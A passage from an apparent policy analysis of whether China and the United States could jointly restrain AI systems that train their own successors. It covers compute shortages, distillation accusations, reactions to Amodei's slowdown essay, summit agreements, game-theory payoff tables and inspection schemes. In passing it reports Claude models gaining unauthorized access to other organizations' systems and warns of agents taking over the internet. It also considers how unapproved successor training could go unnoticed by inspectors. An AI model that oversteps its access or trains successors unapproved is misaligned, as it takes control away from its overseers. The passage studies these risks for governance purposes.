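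Autonomous successor training would remove some of that advantage. An AI researcher can easily propose thousands of ideas, but testing them takes chips that are also needed to serve customers. Suppose an American laboratory has 1,000 units of computing power and uses 60% to serve customers, while a Chinese one has 100 units and uses 80%. The American laboratory has 400 units left for research and the Chinese one has 20, so a tenfold difference in total computing power becomes a twentyfold difference in computing power for experiments. These percentages are invented, but any laboratory with few chips and many customers has little computing power left for research. A Chinese developer might therefore be able to start autonomous successor training a few months after an American one and still gain much less from it.

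### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is a way around the shortage. Companies legitimately distill their own models, but American companies forbid competitors to distill theirs. Remler considers distillation the most important of China's responses to export controls.

The accusations go back to January 2025, when OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Michael Kratsios of the White House later alleged that distillation was also used for Kimi K3. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, the company denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but said R1's base model had learned from web pages that might contain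 AI-written text. That denial came before Anthropic's accusation and does not cover it.

Both sides have an interest in their version. American companies benefit if Washington treats their rivals' success as theft, and Chinese companies would damage their reputation by admitting to it. Even if every accusation is true, the number of exchanges does not measure how much they improved the Chinese models.

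Some Chinese progress cannot have come from distilling a rival's answers. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 uses sparse attention, a method that reduces the calculations needed for long texts and cannot be learned from a chatbot's replies. Z.ai took the method from DeepSeek, its developer, so Chinese developers also learn from one another. The source of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 is harder to judge. SemiAnalysis notes that they all came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a finished base model new skills. Distillation and a laboratory's own work are both most useful at that stage, so the gains could have come from either.

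### If the leader stopped

If the leader stopped, a follower that relied entirely on distillation would catch up and then stall, because it would have no better model to learn from. A follower that relied on its own research would overtake the leader without slowing down. Chinese developers are probably somewhere in between.

Take a follower three months behind on the ECI, with the leader stopped for a year. Assume that the follower keeps up the old pace of 14 points a year until it draws level, which takes three months. What happens in the remaining nine months depends on how fast it can advance alone:

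| Follower's pace without a leader | Lead after one year |
|---|---|
| None | 0 points |
| Half the old pace | About 5 points |
| The full old pace | 10.5 points |

At half pace, the follower would end the year about four and a half months ahead, measured at the old rate of progress. That would be a real loss for the country that stopped, though less than the year that the premise of a less careful rival seems to imply. Limited computing power would slow the follower further. If the follower kept publishing its weights, the former leader could download the new model and learn from it.

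If a ban covered only autonomous successor training, American researchers could keep improving their models with AI assistance. Chinese companies would still have to catch up with those improvements and, if they do distill American models, would have better ones to distill. They would pull ahead only if training successors without people were much faster than training them with people in charge, and if they had enough chips to exploit the difference.

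## Beijing's answer to the American call to slow down in autumn 2026

In 2026 leading figures at American AI laboratories made two proposals for pacing AI development. In late July, employees of the laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement on automated AI research. Dario Amodei's essay of September 12 called for a slowdown together with tighter controls on chip sales to China. Chinese officials and state media responded to the essay by discussing chips and American dominance at length, but they said almost nothing about AI that trains AI.

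### What the Americans proposed

*Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. It says society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Clark reprints the text in *Import AI 467* and describes the difficulty as a giant collective action problem.

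The statement did not call for an immediate slowdown, and Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague. But it is explicitly about automated AI development, and autonomous successor training is the extreme form of that. The text mentions neither China nor chips, so Beijing could have endorsed it without accepting a disadvantage.

The statement had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic by the time thezvi discussed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Clark names only Western laboratories among the signatories' employers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

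Amodei's essay was more urgent and less neutral. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes him as writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world.

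Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei urged Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. He also wanted action against distillation. Altman and Elon Musk later endorsed his essay. Chen (2026), citing Reuters in the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, writes that Amodei thought democracies should slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead.

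That condition explains why he combined the two demands. If American companies stopped completely, chip controls that halved the Chinese pace would make a three-month lead last six months. The controls would allow a longer slowdown without China, but they would also give China a reason not to join it.

### The Chinese replies

The foreign ministry gave the most authoritative reply. On September 14 its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about the essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. He called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development of AI. He did not say whether China would slow down.

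Stan also quotes the commerce ministry as calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Other reports do not appear to confirm the quotation, so it deserves less weight than Guo's answer. Stan points out that the reply treated a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. Trump had rejected a slowdown the day before Guo spoke.

The nationalist Global Times was harsher. Its editorial accused Amodei of following a "Cold War playbook" and trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The editors also argued that excluding China from global AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control". Because they cited this danger as a reason to include China, it is harder for them to dismiss it as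 an American invention. They did not explain what China would do to reduce that danger.

The newspaper also interviewed Chinese experts, whose objections varied:

- Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, thought Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to put America further ahead.
- Xiao Qian, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University, noted that Chinese open-source models are rivals to Anthropic's own products.
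- Xin Qiang, of Fudan University, said governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages".
- Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.
- Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, blamed American zero-sum thinking and called for coordination among major economies.

These experts do not speak for the government. Because a state newspaper chose whom to quote, their agreement that the essay was aimed at China is weak evidence of what Chinese specialists think in general.

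### Whether China objected to restraint or to the terms

Most of these objections are about the terms of a slowdown. Xiang, Xin and the Global Times editors complained that China would have to stay behind or would have no part in making the rules. None of them argued against a slowdown that applied equally to both countries, but nobody said China would join one or described terms it would accept.

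The analyst Ma Jihua came closest to rejecting restraint. He had told Qi that no company would really slow down, and he told Chen that China's progress "will not be constrained by the US". Even here, he was refusing a limit imposed by Americans, which leaves room for one that Beijing helped to write.

Guo would have lost little by saying that China would slow down if the United States did. He did not say so, which is a slightly bad sign for reciprocal restraint. It would be a worse sign if Washington had made an offer, but Guo was answering a private citizen whose president disagreed with him.

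None of the reported replies addresses automated research, although Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement was already starting. Chen's article describes several dangers that American companies had disclosed, including four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, but it does not mention AI training its successor. The interviewers may have been more interested in the attack on China.

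A center at Fudan University had already analyzed an earlier Anthropic proposal for leading laboratories to coordinate a slowdown or pause in training frontier models. The center covered Anthropic's evidence that AI was speeding up research, including a reported 52-fold acceleration in optimizing code, and noted that Anthropic had attached strict limitations to the proposal. Chinese policy experts therefore had access to a serious account of the argument about training, even if the Global Times did not report it.

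### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that Trump's visit to Beijing in May produced new channels for consultation, but that specialists were uncertain of their promise. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two leaders discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more hopeful, crediting the meeting with making the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic.

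Officials preparing for the next summit in New York in September discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators saw Washington's interest in such talks as fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. People who believe that have less reason to make concessions.

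At the White House on September 24, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". Trump had written earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. In public, at least, Xi was more willing than Trump to accept limits.

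But Xi was repeating a phrase from his July speech, and did not mention training or name a decision that people must make.

The governments then published nearly identical accounts of their agreement. ChinaTechNews quotes them side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither account mentions training, automated research or the pace of development.

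*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the AI safety channel and what each side would tell the other. If a model at a Chinese laboratory began training a successor without permission, the channel would be useful only after somebody had noticed and told Beijing. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the resulting working groups.

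The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still called it AI. The discrepancy is small, but it shows that an American description of an agreement with China may not match what Beijing thinks it accepted, and the results of the November meeting are known mainly from such descriptions.

That meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added, "we didn't get into the definition". On the same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulations that sought to control and suppress the technology. Any guardrails consistent with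 that position would probably not include a limit on training.

The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

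Like the nuclear understanding, this one resembles a human-approval rule for training only in form, because a company that lets its model train a successor is not taking military action, even if an army later uses the result. Bessent also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, so he was not offering to slow the laboratories down.

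The public Chinese record of the Shenzhen meeting is less detailed. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi's opening remarks were about keeping relations stable. Beijing does not appear to have published a text that matches Trump's guardrails or Bessent's account of the military understanding. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

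### Britain's Manchester Compact

On November 30 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

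Burnham's warning relates more directly to successor training than anything in the American and Chinese announcements. China belongs to the G20 and would help write the text, which would answer the complaint that Americans want to exclude it. But the G20 works by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could remove any clause on training. China does not appear to have responded by early December.

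### Two payoff tables

Whether an offer of mutual restraint could succeed depends on what each country wants most. Axios described the American laboratories' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by proceeding whatever the other does. The same model can also describe China and the United States. The table below ranks the outcomes for China from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and "proceeding" means allowing autonomous successor training.

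| Prisoner's dilemma | United States holds back | United States proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| China holds back | 3 | 1 |
| China proceeds | 4 | 2 |

If the United States holds back, China gets a payoff of 4 by proceeding and 3 by holding back. If the United States proceeds, China gets 2 by proceeding and 1 by holding back. Proceeding is better in both cases, so trust makes no difference. If American leaders have the same preferences, both countries proceed and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

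An assurance game differs only in that China would rather have both countries hold back than proceed alone. It might prefer this if it thought an AI system beyond human control would harm China no matter who built it.

| Assurance game | United States holds back | United States proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| China holds back | 4 | 1 |
| China proceeds | 3 | 2 |

Here China's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the United States is to hold back. If that probability is p, holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average, and proceeding is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. The two are equal when p is 50%, and holding back is better when p is higher. At 70%, for example, holding back is worth 3.1 and proceeding 2.7.

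Chinese statements mostly fit the assurance game. Xi says both countries should keep AI under control, Guo says vicious competition serves nobody, and Zhou wants the major economies to coordinate. Ma describes a prisoner's dilemma, but he attributes those preferences to American companies, which he says want everyone else to slow down while they keep going. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" would support Ma's reading.

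Even if China wanted mutual restraint, it would still proceed if it doubted that the United States would hold back. If it put the chance of American restraint at 10%, its expected payoff would be 2.1 from proceeding and 1.3 from holding back. China's present conduct therefore cannot show which of the two payoff tables applies, because China would proceed under either one while Washington refuses to slow down.

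Washington has delayed some models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune. But these measures restricted access to models that already existed, so a Chinese official would have little reason to conclude that the United States would also limit training.

Statements cannot settle the matter either. In both tables, China does better if the United States holds back, whatever China does. A Chinese government that secretly intended to proceed would therefore have the same reason to praise cooperation as one that intended to keep its word. The same is true of American statements to China.

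The terms of a deal can also turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose China has the preferences in the assurance table, but a joint halt would freeze it in second place, as Xin fears. If that lowered the value of mutual restraint to China by half a point, to 3.5, China would need to be at least 67% confident of American restraint before holding back. If it lowered the value by a point and a half, to 2.5, China would prefer proceeding alone, which is worth 3. China would then have the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, even if it feared loss of control as much as before.

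This is the best argument that Amodei's two demands conflict. But chip controls also make proceeding less rewarding for China, and a country that expects to lose a race gains more from calling it off. Which effect is larger depends on whether Chinese leaders think they can catch up despite the controls. Their public confidence suggests they do, though they would be unlikely to admit doubts publicly.

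### What outsiders could check

Verification could make each side confident enough that the other is complying for restraint to be in its own interest. It would also test sincerity, since a government that planned to cheat would not want inspectors. Accepting intrusive inspections would therefore be stronger evidence of sincerity than anything China or the United States has said so far.

Large computing clusters are the easiest thing to check. An advanced AI chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so a one-gigawatt site could hold about 700,000 of them. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and thermal images can suggest whether a site is running. Chip sales and electricity records are further evidence.

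The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that China and the United States limit how many gigawatts of new data centers they build. It argues that recursive self-improvement depends heavily on adding capacity, so even a crude limit would delay it considerably. Such a limit would be relatively easy to monitor, but existing clusters would keep running. An equal limit on new construction would also preserve America's much larger stock of chips, the kind of frozen advantage that Xin objected to. An equal limit on total capacity would let China keep building while the United States stopped, which Washington would be unlikely to accept.

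Individual training runs are harder to detect. A chip from the generation of Nvidia's H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and training might use 40% of that. With 10,000 such chips, a developer could complete a run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 in 17 days. The site would use only about 14 megawatts and look like an ordinary data center from the outside. A run as large as the estimate for GPT-5 would take the same chips more than six months. Cluster monitoring would therefore be better at detecting a leader's largest runs than those of a follower that needs less computing power.

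A satellite also cannot show what the chips are doing. Training in which a model generates huge numbers of answers looks much like serving customers, and telling them apart would require records from the chips or access to the site. Some Chinese training may happen in rented data centers abroad, whose owners could keep such records. Washington's November restrictions cover such rentals, so they may move some training back to China, where foreigners can see less of it.

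Human approval is even harder to verify, because a training run that engineers designed and approved can use the same chips, electricity and code as one that an AI system started by itself. Inspectors would need the company's own records of who made each decision.

The two governments could make this easier by requiring a named person to sign an approval before every large run and file it with an inspectorate. Inspectors could then compare the approvals with the chips' own records to look for unapproved runs. They could also interview engineers and protect those who reported violations. The approvals would show that someone had signed, but not that they understood the plan or could have refused. Inspectors would also see some of each country's most valuable secrets, which both governments would be reluctant to allow.

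Inspectors would not have to examine every large run. If they checked a random 20% and could always recognize a violation, a laboratory that let its models train ten successors in turn would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of being caught at least once. A laboratory that needed only two successors would have a 36% chance.
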